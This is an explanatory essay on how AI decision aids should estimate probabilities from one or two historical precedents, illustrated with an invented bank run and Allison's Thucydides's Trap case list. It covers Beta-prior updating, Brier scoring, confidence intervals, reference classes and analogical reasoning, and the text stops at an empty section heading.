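# How AI decision aids should reason from one or two historical precedents

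## What is an AI decision aid asked to do when history offers only one or two cases?

An AI decision aid is an AI system that gives forecasts, comparisons or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. Many such systems, like the software that flags doubtful loans for a bank supervisor, draw on thousands of past examples. But bank runs, pandemics and wars are rare and never quite alike, so an official who wants to know how the present one will go may find only one or two earlier episodes worth comparing with it. Historians and statisticians knew about this problem long before computers. It now concerns AI because officials ask AI systems about such events, and a chatbot will give a fluent, exact-looking answer however few past cases there are.

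### A run on one bank

In an invented case, depositors are pulling their money out of one bank, and the finance ministry has until Monday morning to decide whether to guarantee deposits at all the others. A needless guarantee is expensive and may frighten people, but doing nothing while the run spreads would probably cost far more. An official asks an AI decision aid whether the run will spread to other banks. Only two similar runs are on record, and both spread.

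Answering the official's question takes three steps: finding past runs that are comparable with this one, turning them into a probability, and saying how well supported that probability is. An answer like "both earlier runs spread, so this one very likely will too" gives little attention to the first two steps and omits the third, so the official can't tell where judgement was used.

The first task is to find comparable cases. A precedent is a past episode that someone uses as evidence about how a present one will go. The reference class is the set of past cases from which one takes a frequency, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that class. Here the reference class has two members and the outcome occurred in both, so the base rate is 100%. But someone had to decide that these two bank runs were similar to the present one and that others were not. If the ministry includes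 every bank run in every country since 1900, it will have many more cases, but most of them will look less like the present one.

An estimate of the probability of contagion has to start from a prior, meaning the probabilities one held before counting the precedents. Contagion happened in both of the ministry's cases, but that doesn't make it certain. Suppose one adviser thinks most runs stay at a single bank because depositors elsewhere trust their deposit insurance. Another thinks banks tend to own the same bad assets, so trouble at one suggests trouble at the others. They will reach different estimates from the same two cases, even if both do the arithmetic correctly, but would nearly agree if they had two hundred well-matched cases. The ministry has a thin precedent, which is a record with so few independent comparable cases that the estimate depends mostly on prior assumptions.

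Likelihood and confidence need to be kept separate here, though ordinary speech mixes them up. Likelihood is the stated probability that the event will happen. Confidence is how well supported that probability is, regardless of how high it is. An official ought to treat an 80% likelihood based on two bank runs differently from an 80% likelihood based on four hundred.

A large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) may well have trained on the inquiry reports, memoirs and years of newspaper coverage of both runs. That material could help a good deal in judging whether the two runs resemble the present one, but it is still evidence from only two runs, however many articles cover each.

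### How to score a probability

Suppose the system gives a 70% chance that a bank run will spread to other banks. If the run stays at one bank, that doesn't make the forecast wrong, because it left a 30% chance of that outcome. Judging a forecaster takes many forecasts, and one thing to check is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happened. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur.

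Forecasting skill includes both calibration and the ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. A forecaster who gave 60% to every run that went on to spread and 40% to every run that did not would separate the two groups perfectly but be poorly calibrated, because the runs given 60% spread every time. A forecaster who knows that three runs in ten spread, and always says 30%, is well calibrated but can't help anyone tell a dangerous run from a harmless one.

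Weather forecasters met the problem early. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that the checking of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, largely because people could not agree on a scale of goodness. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and the score that he proposed now carries his name. For events that either happen or do not, its usual form is

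B = (1/n) × [(p₁ − x₁)² + (p₂ − x₂)² + … + (pₙ − xₙ)²]

where n is the number of forecasts, each p is a stated probability between 0 and 1, and each x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If the system gave 70% and the run spread, that forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the run did not spread, it scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

Squaring the gap between p and x rewards the forecaster for stating the true probability. If that probability is 70%, stating 70% scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average. Stating 100% scores 0 seven times in ten and 1 the other three, which averages 0.30. If the score were instead the plain distance between p and x, stating 70% would average 0.42 and stating 100% would average 0.30, so exaggerating would earn the better (lower) score. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster optimises it on average only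 by stating the true probability.

The general case takes one line. If the event's real probability is q and the forecaster states p, the average Brier score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The left-hand part is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when p equals q. The right-hand part remains however well informed the forecaster is, because the event is partly a matter of chance. In practice, a ministry that sees a bank run once in a generation will wait a very long time for n to become large.

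### Two coins at 50%

The split between error and chance matters a great deal when cases are few, and a pair of coins shows why.

There are two coins. One is known to be fair. The other has never been tossed and comes from a maker of trick coins, half of which land heads 80% of the time and half 20% of the time. The two kinds of trick coin look the same. The probability of heads on the next toss is 50% for either coin, because the trick coin is equally likely to be of either kind and 80% and 20% average to 50%.

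If each coin is tossed once and both come up heads, the estimated chance of heads on the next toss stays at 50% for the fair coin. For the trick coin it rises to 68%, because a heads-heavy coin was four times as likely as a tails-heavy one to produce that result. After three heads, the fair coin is still at 50% and the trick coin is at about 79%. The trick coin's estimate can never pass 80%, because even a heads-heavy coin lands tails one time in five.

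So the same 50% can stand for two different states of knowledge. The fair coin's uncertainty is all chance, but with the trick coin the forecaster also doesn't know the probability itself. More cases would reduce this second-order uncertainty. The Brier score can't distinguish the two states on a first toss, because a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 for either coin, whichever way it lands. The difference shows only afterwards, when the forecaster revises the estimate for the trick coin or fails to.

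*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a paper on military decision aids, uses a fair coin to show that plentiful data can still leave the next outcome uncertain. Enough tosses would make an observer almost certain that the chance of heads is 50%, but would not help predict the next toss. The paper argues against the hope, expressed in a Russian statement on military AI, of "eliminating uncertainty" from the assessment of a situation. No amount of data can do that for a question like where the enemy will move next.

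The bank run is uncertain in two ways. Whether a rumour catches on over a particular weekend is partly luck, and a longer record would not change that. A longer record would show how readily such runs spread, but the record grows slowly. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, cite a database of crises in which the typical country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, suffers a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43. They add that new crises are often unlike earlier ones because authorities take precautions against the trouble they see coming, so the crises that still happen tend to be ones they did not foresee. They also worry that data-driven algorithms will give confident advice in this field on questions for which they have almost no relevant data.

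### What governments do now

A head of government has described asking an AI system for something close to precedents. Min (2025), in *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*, reported that Ulf Kristersson often turned to ChatGPT and a French chatbot for a second opinion, with questions such as "What have others done?" and whether to think the complete opposite. His press secretary called it a sounding board and said that no security-sensitive information went in. Kristersson was talking about governing in general, not a crisis, but the finance ministry is asking the same question under time pressure.

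Central banks' established uses of AI are mostly ones with plenty of data. The BIS's *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), a report by the Bank for International Settlements to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, describes a Federal Reserve tool that finds relevant passages in millions of supervisory files, and a Brazilian one that identifies borrowers whose likely losses lenders understate. For crises, according to the report, AI models have limited value on their own because data are sparse and each episode is unique, so they should be combined with human expertise and economic reasoning. A footnote adds that authorities are exploring the use of generative AI to simulate how fast rumours would spread in a bank run and how they would affect deposits. This is very close to the invented case, though exploring a use falls short of relying on it.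 Adrian (2026), in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, names the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Canada among those that use machine learning to spot anomalies and emerging risks. Adrian warns that supervisors who rely too heavily on automated outputs will have blind spots during stress, when such gaps are most dangerous.

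In the United States, the Federal Emergency Management Agency uses AI to assess storm damage from satellite images, according to the OECD's *AI in Government*. This task measures damage that has already happened, so it doesn't require a theory of how the current disaster resembles the last one. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), an evidence review that European science academies prepared for the European Commission, found that AI models do best on hazards that recur often in similar settings. For rare events they may have too little data, and current models can be overconfident, especially when they are wrong. The review reports growing use of language models as a "co-pilot" for crisis decisions, but only sparse research on that use.

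The gravest examples come from war. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports, citing senior US officials, that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, a data-fusion and decision-support program, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons in the air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. NATO announced in August that its own Maven system was fully operational, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists planning and generative AI among Maven's functions. Picking targets is largely a matter of reading current intelligence, but simulating how a battle will go is closer to reasoning from precedent. US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude for such simulations too, according to a Wall Street Journal report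 cited in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). How it used Claude is not public (The Soufan Center, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell whether the simulations drew on past campaigns, or on how many.

### What people propose

Probasco and colleagues list military applications that governments and companies have proposed, including forecasting political instability and estimating the chance that a plan of action will succeed. They recommend extra scrutiny for such systems unless the predictions rest on well-understood physical laws and directly applicable data. That exception would cover ballistics but not predictions of a war's outcome.

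In finance, *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) proposes that central banks have their own AI engines, linked directly to private banks' systems so that they could ask how those systems would react to a shock. It also proposes emergency lending that starts automatically once market indicators cross a set threshold. Both proposals are meant to speed up the response, because Danielsson and Uthemann expect a crisis that used to unfold over days or weeks to take minutes or hours once AI systems on all sides decide to run, which is too fast for any committee to meet. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) reaches much the same proposals using a game-theoretic model in which the likelihood of a crisis depends on how effectively the authorities engage with AI.

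This is hard to reconcile with another argument in their 2025 paper, that AI is least reliable when it is needed for the most important decisions, because every crisis differs from those in the data. Speed may be a good enough reason to automate anyway. Automatic lending would spare the ministry its weekend of deliberation, but somebody would still have to choose the threshold in advance, using the same few past crises.

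Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) doubt that an AI system would stay in a purely advisory role for long, though such a role might seem safer. Officials who come to trust the system on easier questions may grow to depend on it and find that they have no alternative to taking its advice.

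## How much can one or two cases tell you about a probability?

Two bank runs that both spread can't justify certainty that a third run will spread. For any given prior, you can calculate how far below 100% the estimate should be with a little algebra.

### The arithmetic of two cases

Let p be the probability that a run of this kind spreads. The trick coin had only two possible values of p, 20% and 80%, but for a bank run p could be anything from 0 to 1. Statisticians often describe their prior beliefs about such a p with a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which gives each possible value a weight proportional to

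pᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

The positive numbers a and b set the shape of the curve. The forecaster's estimate is the average value of p under the curve, a/(a + b).

Now suppose that k of n past runs spread. If the runs were independent and all had the same p, the chance of that record is proportional to pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Under Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities when evidence arrives, the forecaster multiplies the prior weight of each p by this chance and gets

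pᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹

This is another Beta distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b. Its average is the new estimate:

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

The prior therefore works like a + b imaginary cases, a of which ended in contagion, to which the forecaster adds the real ones. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, describes the result as an average of the prior estimate and the observed frequency, weighted by the number of imaginary cases and the number of real ones, respectively.

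Here is what three priors make of the same records:

| Prior | Imaginary cases | Estimate with no record | After 2 of 2 spread | After 0 of 2 spread | After 140 of 200 spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 50% | 75% | 25% | 70% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 1 | 50% | 83% | 17% | 70% |
| Sceptical, Beta(1, 9) | 10 | 10% | 25% | 8% | 67% |

The uniform prior gives every value of p equal weight. The Jeffreys prior favours values near 0 and 1, and is attractive because it gives consistent answers whether one works in probabilities or odds. An adviser who trusts deposit insurance and expects one run in ten to spread might hold the sceptical prior. This prior counts as ten imaginary cases, so two real cases in which the run spread get a sixth of the total weight and raise the adviser's estimate from 10% to 25%. That is a large change, but the adviser still thinks contagion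 unlikely. With 200 real cases, the three forecasters' estimates are within three percentage points of one another.

We can fairly ask the sceptical adviser where the ten imaginary cases came from. Long experience of how insured depositors behave might justify that many, but a hunch probably wouldn't.

With the uniform prior, the formula becomes (k + 1)/(n + 2), the rule of succession that Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. Laplace applied it to some 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day, but added that anyone who understood why it rises should be far more certain. The economist John Maynard Keynes mocked the rule in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921): "No other formula in the alchemy of logic has exerted more astonishing powers." Keynes objected that the theory gets exact numbers out of "an equally balanced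 ignorance". Keynes's example was the ministry's own situation, in which one thing has accompanied another twice. (Keynes printed the resulting odds as two to one, but the rule gives three to one.)

Leaving the prior out doesn't solve this. Setting a and b to zero gives the plain frequency k/n, which is 100% whether the outcome occurred in one case out of one or two out of two. Bernard calls this choice "too data-glued". An AI decision aid that answers "both spread, so this one will" has in effect set a and b to zero.

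### How much two cases rule out

A confidence interval seems to avoid the argument about priors, because calculating it doesn't require one. The exact interval includes every value of p that would not make the observed record too unlikely. If p were about 16%, two runs would both spread only about 2.5% of the time (0.158 × 0.158 = 0.025), which is the cutoff for the lower end of the usual two-sided 95% interval. No value is excluded at the upper end, since a p of 100% fits the record perfectly, so the interval runs from about 16% to 100%.

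So two out of two is decent evidence that contagion isn't rare, but it shows little else. The interval includes the sceptical adviser's 25% as well as the 75% and the 83%. The "95%" means that the method, used repeatedly, would produce intervals containing the true value at least 95% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance that p lies between these limits.

The shortcut in many textbooks does much worse. It takes the observed frequency f plus or minus about 2√(f(1 − f)/n). When f is 100%, the square root is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Software that applies the shortcut without checking the sample size will therefore report certainty from two cases.

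Suppose instead that both earlier runs stayed contained. If p, the probability that a run doesn't stay contained, were 78%, two runs would both stay contained about 5% of the time (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05), so the one-sided 95% upper limit on p is about 78%. A ministry with only that record therefore can't rule out a 75% probability that the next run won't stay contained.

Long records of rare events are also less informative than they look. One banking crisis in 80 years suggests an annual rate of 1.25%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.03% to 7%, which is between one crisis in 3,000 years and one in 15. The calculation also treats all 80 years as alike, although banking has changed a lot in that time.

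The exact interval depends on why the count stopped at 80 years. If the ministry chose the period in advance, the upper limit is about 7%. If someone counted until the first crisis, which came in year 80, the upper limit is about 4.6%, even though the data are still one crisis in 80 years. Bernard lists this dependence among the difficulties of such methods. The Beta update avoids this problem because it uses only the counts, but it needs a prior.

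### Borrowing from other kinds of crisis

Related events can provide a better prior. Suppose the ministry also has records of 40 other financial panics (these figures are invented). Trouble spread in 5 of 10 runs on investment funds, 6 of 20 attacks on currencies and 1 of 10 insurer failures, for a total of 12 of the 40, or 30%.

The ministry could ignore these and estimate 100% from its two bank runs alone, or it could pool all the cases and get 33% (14 of 42). Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. The forecaster assumes that each kind of crisis has its own p and that these values come from a common Beta distribution. The forecaster then estimates that distribution's a and b from all the groups together and uses it as the prior for bank runs.

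The more the groups differ, the less the other groups should affect the estimate for bank runs. If the kinds of crisis are fairly alike, the common prior might be worth ten cases, Beta(3, 7), and the estimate for bank runs is (3 + 2)/(10 + 2), about 42%. If they differ widely, the prior might be worth only two cases, Beta(0.6, 1.4), and the estimate is 65%. Three groups are too few to settle which is right, because either chance alone or real differences could produce frequencies of 50%, 30% and 10% in groups this small. Partial pooling gives the prior a basis in data, but the forecaster still has to judge how alike the groups are.

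Pooling assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them wouldn't change the forecaster's probabilities. For the two bank runs, this means that it doesn't matter which came first. For the kinds of crisis, it means that before looking at the figures, the forecaster had no reason to expect one kind to be more contagious than another. But depositors can move their money in minutes, while many insurance customers can't, which is a reason to expect bank runs to be more contagious. If that difference matters as much as it seems to, pooling with insurers makes the bank-run estimate too low. The forecaster can drop the insurers, include the speed of withdrawal in the model, or give less similar cases less weight. Each option requires judgements that can't be drawn from the two bank runs.

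### When two cases are worth less than two

The formula treats each precedent as an independent draw. Crises are seldom independent, because people remember the last one. Depositors may have rushed to withdraw during the second run because they had watched the first one spread, in which case the first run partly caused the second.

Survey statisticians have a correction for correlated cases. If r is the correlation between cases, n cases carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, which is called the effective number of cases. At a correlation of 0.5, two bank runs count as 1.33 cases, and a uniform prior gives an estimate of 70% instead of 75%. If the second run added no independent information, the two count as one case, and the estimate is 67%. The estimate falls only slightly, but the exact interval for one case out of one runs from 2.5% to 100%, so the data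 no longer support even the modest conclusion that contagion isn't rare. Two cases are too few to measure r, so it has to come from knowledge of what happened, such as why depositors at the second bank panicked.

Officials learn as well. If the government brought in deposit insurance after the first run, p has changed, and the old runs are evidence about a banking system that no longer exists. Counting the old runs as fewer cases doesn't fix this, because the estimate may be too high or too low by an amount you can't work out from the old record.

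Selection bias may be an even bigger problem. A bank run that brings down five banks gets an inquiry and several books, while one that ends within days may get only a paragraph in a local newspaper. Suppose that 20 of 100 runs spread, and that records survive for all 20 of those but only 8 of the 80 that didn't. Runs that spread would make up 71% of the surviving record, although the true rate is 20%. Two cases drawn at random from that record would both show contagion about half the time, compared with about 4% of the time for two drawn from all 100.

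In the extreme case where only runs that spread are recorded, both recorded runs would have spread whatever p is. They therefore give no reason to update, and the estimate stays at 50% for the uniform prior and 10% for the sceptical one. Searching old supervisory files for runs that did not spread may therefore be more useful than refining the formula. Finding one would lower the uniform-prior estimate from 75% to 60%.

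### The weight of evidence

The ministry lacks what Keynes called weight, which is the total amount of relevant evidence, both favourable and unfavourable. The probability of a conclusion depends instead on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight, because it gives "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". Keynes illustrates this with two urns of black and white balls, which work like the fair coin and the trick coin. The chance of drawing white is a half for both, but that probability has more weight behind it for the urn whose contents are known.

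The width of an interval is often a good measure of the weight of evidence, but Keynes warned that the two are not necessarily linked. Under the uniform prior, the middle 95% of the forecaster's belief about p spans 2.5% to 97.5% before the two bank runs and 29% to 99% after them. The sceptical adviser's range widens, from roughly 0.3% to 34% before the runs to 6% to 52% after them, because the new evidence contradicted what the adviser expected. A narrow range can therefore come from a strong prior, even when there is little evidence.

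Keynes doubted that his theory of weight had much practical significance. But weight does seem to matter for the second-order uncertainty that comes with a thin record, if only because it indicates how far the next case should move the estimate. If the record is two out of two, one contained run moves a forecaster with a uniform prior from 75% to 60%. If the record is 150 out of 200, it moves the same forecaster from 74.8% to 74.4%.

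### One number or a range?

Philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether a forecaster with so little evidence should assign a single probability. The alternative is an imprecise probability, which is a range or, more exactly, a set of probability distributions that the evidence doesn't exclude.

The best argument for ranges is that no single probability follows from ignorance. The uniform and Jeffreys priors are both meant to express ignorance, but after the same two bank runs they put the chance of contagion at 75% and 83%. The answer also depends on how the forecaster divides up the outcomes, even when the evidence is the same. If the forecaster splits "spreads" into "spreads to a few banks" and "spreads to the whole system", and starts with one imaginary case for each of the three outcomes, the chance of contagion becomes 80%. If the forecaster instead splits "stays at one bank"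 into "the bank survives" and "the bank fails", it becomes 60%.

The statistician Walley made it a principle that inferences should not depend on such labels, and in 1996 he published a model that satisfies it. The forecaster sets the prior's strength equal to s imaginary cases but leaves their outcomes unspecified. If k of n real cases spread, the probability ranges from k/(n + s), if none of the imaginary cases spread, to (k + s)/(n + s), if all of them did. When two out of two real cases spread, the range is 67% to 100% with s at 1 and 50% to 100% with s at 2. Bernard mentions these two values of s as the usual suggestions. With 200 cases and s at 2, the range is about one percentage point wide.

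This fairly describes the view of someone who knows nothing else, but it doesn't cover every reasonable opinion, such as the sceptical adviser's 25%, which falls outside both ranges. To include it, s would have to be at least six. At six, the range is 25% to 100%, which is not much narrower than the exact confidence interval.

How people bet also provides evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. Yet they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think blue is more likely. If they simply want to maximise expected winnings, no assignment of a single probability to each colour fits both choices. If they give blue a range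 of probabilities instead, the choices make sense as a preference for known odds.

The best argument for a single probability is that someone with a range can turn down a guaranteed profit. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines two bets on a claim such as rain tomorrow, offered one straight after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a single probability will accept at least one, because A is attractive below 60% and B above 40%. But someone whose probability is "10% to 80%" can find each bet optional and turn down both. A rule could prevent this by making everyone bet on the midpoint, 45%, but then the evidence would have to fix exact betting odds, which the range was meant to avoid.

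Defenders of ranges have replies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics found a decision rule for ranges that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum, though the rule gives odd results in other problems. Others argue that difficulty in choosing doesn't prove the beliefs were wrong. On the point about weight, supporters of single numbers reply that weight shows up in how far the number moves when new evidence arrives, as in the drop from 75% to 60%. That seems right, but it doesn't justify preferring bets with known odds.

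Ranges can also prevent a forecaster from learning. A forecaster who starts with the full range from 0 to 100% for some hypothesis, and rules out no prior, will still have that range after any amount of ordinary evidence. Walley's model avoids this only by capping the strength of the prior at a value s. Nothing in the two bank runs determines s, so the forecaster still has to make an arbitrary choice, which ranges were supposed to make unnecessary.

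A finance ministry's forecaster can state one number, with the prior behind it, and show how far the number moves under other priors that a sensible person might hold (here, from 25% to 83%). This doesn't require settling what a perfectly rational agent would believe. The ministry should insist on the number as well as the range, because a system that gave only ranges would be much harder to hold to account. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) argue in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, building on an impossibility theorem by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities. This means no score can do for ranges what the Brier score does for single numbers.

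## Which past cases should be counted as comparable?

The calculations so far assumed that the ministry's two bank runs were the right ones to count. But any bank run belongs to many sets at once, such as runs on regional banks, runs on banks with mostly uninsured depositors, and runs since people began to bank by phone. The share of runs that spread, and with it the base rate, will differ from set to set. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this as the problem of the reference class in *The Theory of Probability* (1949).

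Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the reference class problem affects the main rival accounts of probability as well as the one that defines it as a frequency. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, but it returns with any rule that ties beliefs to evidence. Hájek concluded that conditional probabilities are the basic kind. There is a probability that a bank run spreads given that the bank is regional, and another given that its depositors are uninsured, but there may be no unconditional probability that it spreads. An adviser therefore has good reason to state the conditions, though the official still has to know which ones to act on.

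### The narrowest class

Reichenbach advised using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". A life insurer can do this because there are thousands of records even for fifty-year-old men with a particular disease. The ministry runs out of cases almost at once. If it counts only regional banks with uninsured depositors and heavy property lending, it may find one past case, which can only give a frequency of 0% or 100%, and adding another detail would leave it with no cases at all.

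The condition about reliable statistics should stop the narrowing before then, but Reichenbach's rule doesn't give the stopping point. Suppose, as a rough example, that the true chance of this kind of run spreading is 50%. The frequency in two perfectly matched cases will typically miss that by about 35 percentage points (the root-mean-square error), because it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The frequency in 40 looser cases, from a class whose true rate is 35%, will typically miss by only about 17 points, even though the class's rate is 15 points off. The looser class gives the better estimate unless its true rate is off by about 35 points or more, but the ministry can't measure that gap without a good number of well-matched cases.

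There may also be no single narrowest class. Suppose that runs spread 10% of the time when the bank has insured depositors and 60% of the time when it has heavy property lending, and that the bank in trouble has both features. If nobody has recorded what happened at banks with both, the two percentages don't determine how likely this run is to spread. Reichenbach recognised this and said the probability calculus can't help. Cheng (2009), in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, proposed that courts treat the choice of class as a choice between statistical models, using a standard criterion that rewards fit and penalises complexity. That's sensible with hundreds of cases, but when there are only two, almost any model can fit them.

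### If probabilities are model predictions

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that the reference class problem isn't a problem. On this account, every probability comes from a prediction method that uses some features of the situation to compute a number and ignores the rest. The doctors who told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer presumably looked up the frequency among women with her gene mutation. Other doctors might have used other features or another table. Höltgen's view is that there is no true individual risk to discover, so no class is uniquely right. People instead choose a method they expect to be calibrated on the events they care about.

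This removes the philosophical puzzle, but the ministry still has to decide which method to trust. Höltgen's answer relies on track record, since a method that was calibrated on a large sample will probably be calibrated on similar events. Suppose that a method's forecasts are off by 20 points on average, all in the same direction. Höltgen derives an upper limit on the share of samples in which the method would look less than 5 points off. For d forecasts, the limit is

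e^(−d × 0.15² / 2)

This is about 10% for 200 forecasts and 0.4% for 500. For two forecasts, the same formula gives 98%, which is almost no protection. Höltgen concedes this for rare, grave decisions, where "it seems too big of an assumption to hope for calibration", and suggests more risk aversion in such cases.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) reaches the compatible conclusion that statistical tools can keep the reference class problem small when a system makes predictions about many individuals, but can't settle the probability for one individual. The tools are therefore less useful to the ministry, which has a single bank run to assess, than to a bank that scores a million loans.

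### Twelve wars in sixteen rivalries

A well-known warning about war between the United States and China shows how much the choice of comparison cases can matter. The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison and a team at Harvard's Belfer Center looked for every case since about 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. They named the danger after Thucydides, who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen cases, twelve of which ended in war. In the Belfer Center's 2015 article *The Thucydides Trap*, Allison wrote that "judging by the historical record, war is more likely than not."

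The four peaceful cases are Portugal and Spain in the 1490s, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth century, the United States and the Soviet Union, and Britain and France facing a reunified Germany. The last two are the only cases on the list since 1945, and the American-Soviet case is the only one in which both sides had nuclear weapons.

| Reference class | Wars | Cases | Frequency | Estimate with a uniform prior |
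|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list | 12 | 16 | 75% | 72% |
| Up to 1945 | 12 | 14 | 86% | 81% |
| Since 1945 | 0 | 2 | 0% | 25% |
| Both rivals nuclear-armed | 0 | 1 | 0% | 33% |

An adviser can therefore use the same list to quote a war rate of 0%, from the two recent cases, or 86%, from the other fourteen, without miscounting. The two recent cases can't show that the danger has passed, because, as with two contained bank runs, the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 78%, which is higher than the rate for the whole list. But the pattern is hard to dismiss, since both recent cases would have been peaceful only 5% of the time if the four peaceful cases had fallen at random among the sixteen. Nuclear weapons are an independent reason to separate the recent cases, because they have made war between great powers far more destructive. In a review of Allison's *Destined for War*, MacDougall (2017)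 notes that Allison calls such a war "madness" and asks whether we must then discount analogies from before the nuclear age.

Critics have also questioned which cases are on the list. According to MacDougall, between 2012 and 2014 Allison cited 11 wars in 15 cases, from 2015 he cited 12 in 16, and he later swapped one peaceful case for another. The project's website listed 14 more candidates, seven of which led to war. Adding them all would make 19 wars in 30 cases, or 63%.

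Allison's team replies in the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* that the usual concerns about selection bias don't apply, because it followed leading historians and tried to include every case. That argument works only if people can agree on which cases qualify. The team acknowledges that no agreed measure of national power exists, and New York University researchers who re-examined the project found that it had never formally defined "ruling power" or "rising power". *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations* (Chan, 2021) raises concerns about both selection bias and measurement.

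Even a case that everyone would include can be hard to code. In a discussion of an earlier book by Chan (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020), in *Roundtable XII-2*), the political scientist Jack Levy objects that Allison mischaracterises World War I as a struggle between Britain and Germany, when Germany mainly felt threatened by a rising Russia. The case file does discuss the Russian rivalry, and the case would still count as a war if it were recoded. But Germany would become the ruling power, so an American president looking for lessons would have to compare the United States with Germany instead of Britain.

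The sixteen cases also overlap, so the list contains fewer than sixteen independent cases. World War II accounts for two of the twelve wars, and the Hapsburgs' wars with France were entangled with their wars against the Ottomans, whose help the French king had sought.

Allison has accepted part of this criticism. Hanania's *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, a hostile and openly political essay, quotes Allison as replying "Agreed" to the charge that the data set is too small to support claims about regularities, and adding that the purpose was to explore a phenomenon. That purpose is reasonable but doesn't fit well with using the list to call war more likely than not. Hanania also mentions recent power shifts that led to no war, such as China's rise relative to Russia. Counting that case would make the record for nuclear-armed rivals zero wars in two cases.

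### Surface and structure

Choosing comparable cases requires some idea of which similarities matter. Psychologists distinguish surface similarity, meaning shared details such as names and settings, from structural similarity, meaning causes that are connected in the same way. Two bank runs in the same city may have little structural similarity. A run on an investment fund might be a better guide to the ministry's problem if the fund had to sell assets that other institutions also held, because the forced sales would hurt those institutions too.

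People are poor at noticing, unprompted, that two problems share a structure. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980) and later experiments, Gick and Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that at full strength would also destroy healthy tissue. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of students thought of it unaided. Others had first read about a general who split up an army so that it could reach a fortress by several roads. Around 30% of these students solved the problem without a hint, and about 75% did once they were told that the story would help, so many had a useful precedent in mind but didn't think to use it.

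Surface details can also have too much influence. Gilovich (1981), in *Seeing the Past in the Present*, gave students an imaginary foreign crisis with incidental details that recalled either World War II or Vietnam. Refugees, for instance, fled in boxcars in the World War II version and in small boats in the Vietnam version. Students who read the World War II version recommended stronger intervention, although the details had no bearing on the decision. Governments have made similar mistakes in real crises.

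Richard Neustadt and Ernest May designed a procedure to prevent this in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Officials first sort their beliefs about the present situation into what is known, unclear and presumed. Then, for each precedent that comes to mind, they list its similarities to and differences from the present before drawing any lesson. Allison recalls in his article that May would draw a line down a sheet of paper and put at least half a dozen entries on each side. MacDougall recommends applying the method to each of Allison's cases, in addition to counting them.

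The Soviet Union is one possible precedent for China. In both rivalries with the United States, both sides have nuclear weapons, their political systems are opposed, and American allies lie close to the rival's borders. But the Soviet economy never overtook the American one, while China's had done so by 2014, adjusted for local prices. China also trades far more with the United States than the Soviet Union did. Listing these features doesn't show how much each one matters. A useful test is whether the earlier case would probably have ended differently if the feature had been different. By this test, nuclear weapons matter a great deal, since most historians credit them with preventing direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The effect of trade is harder to judge, because Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914 and fought anyway.

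### Weighting cases by similarity

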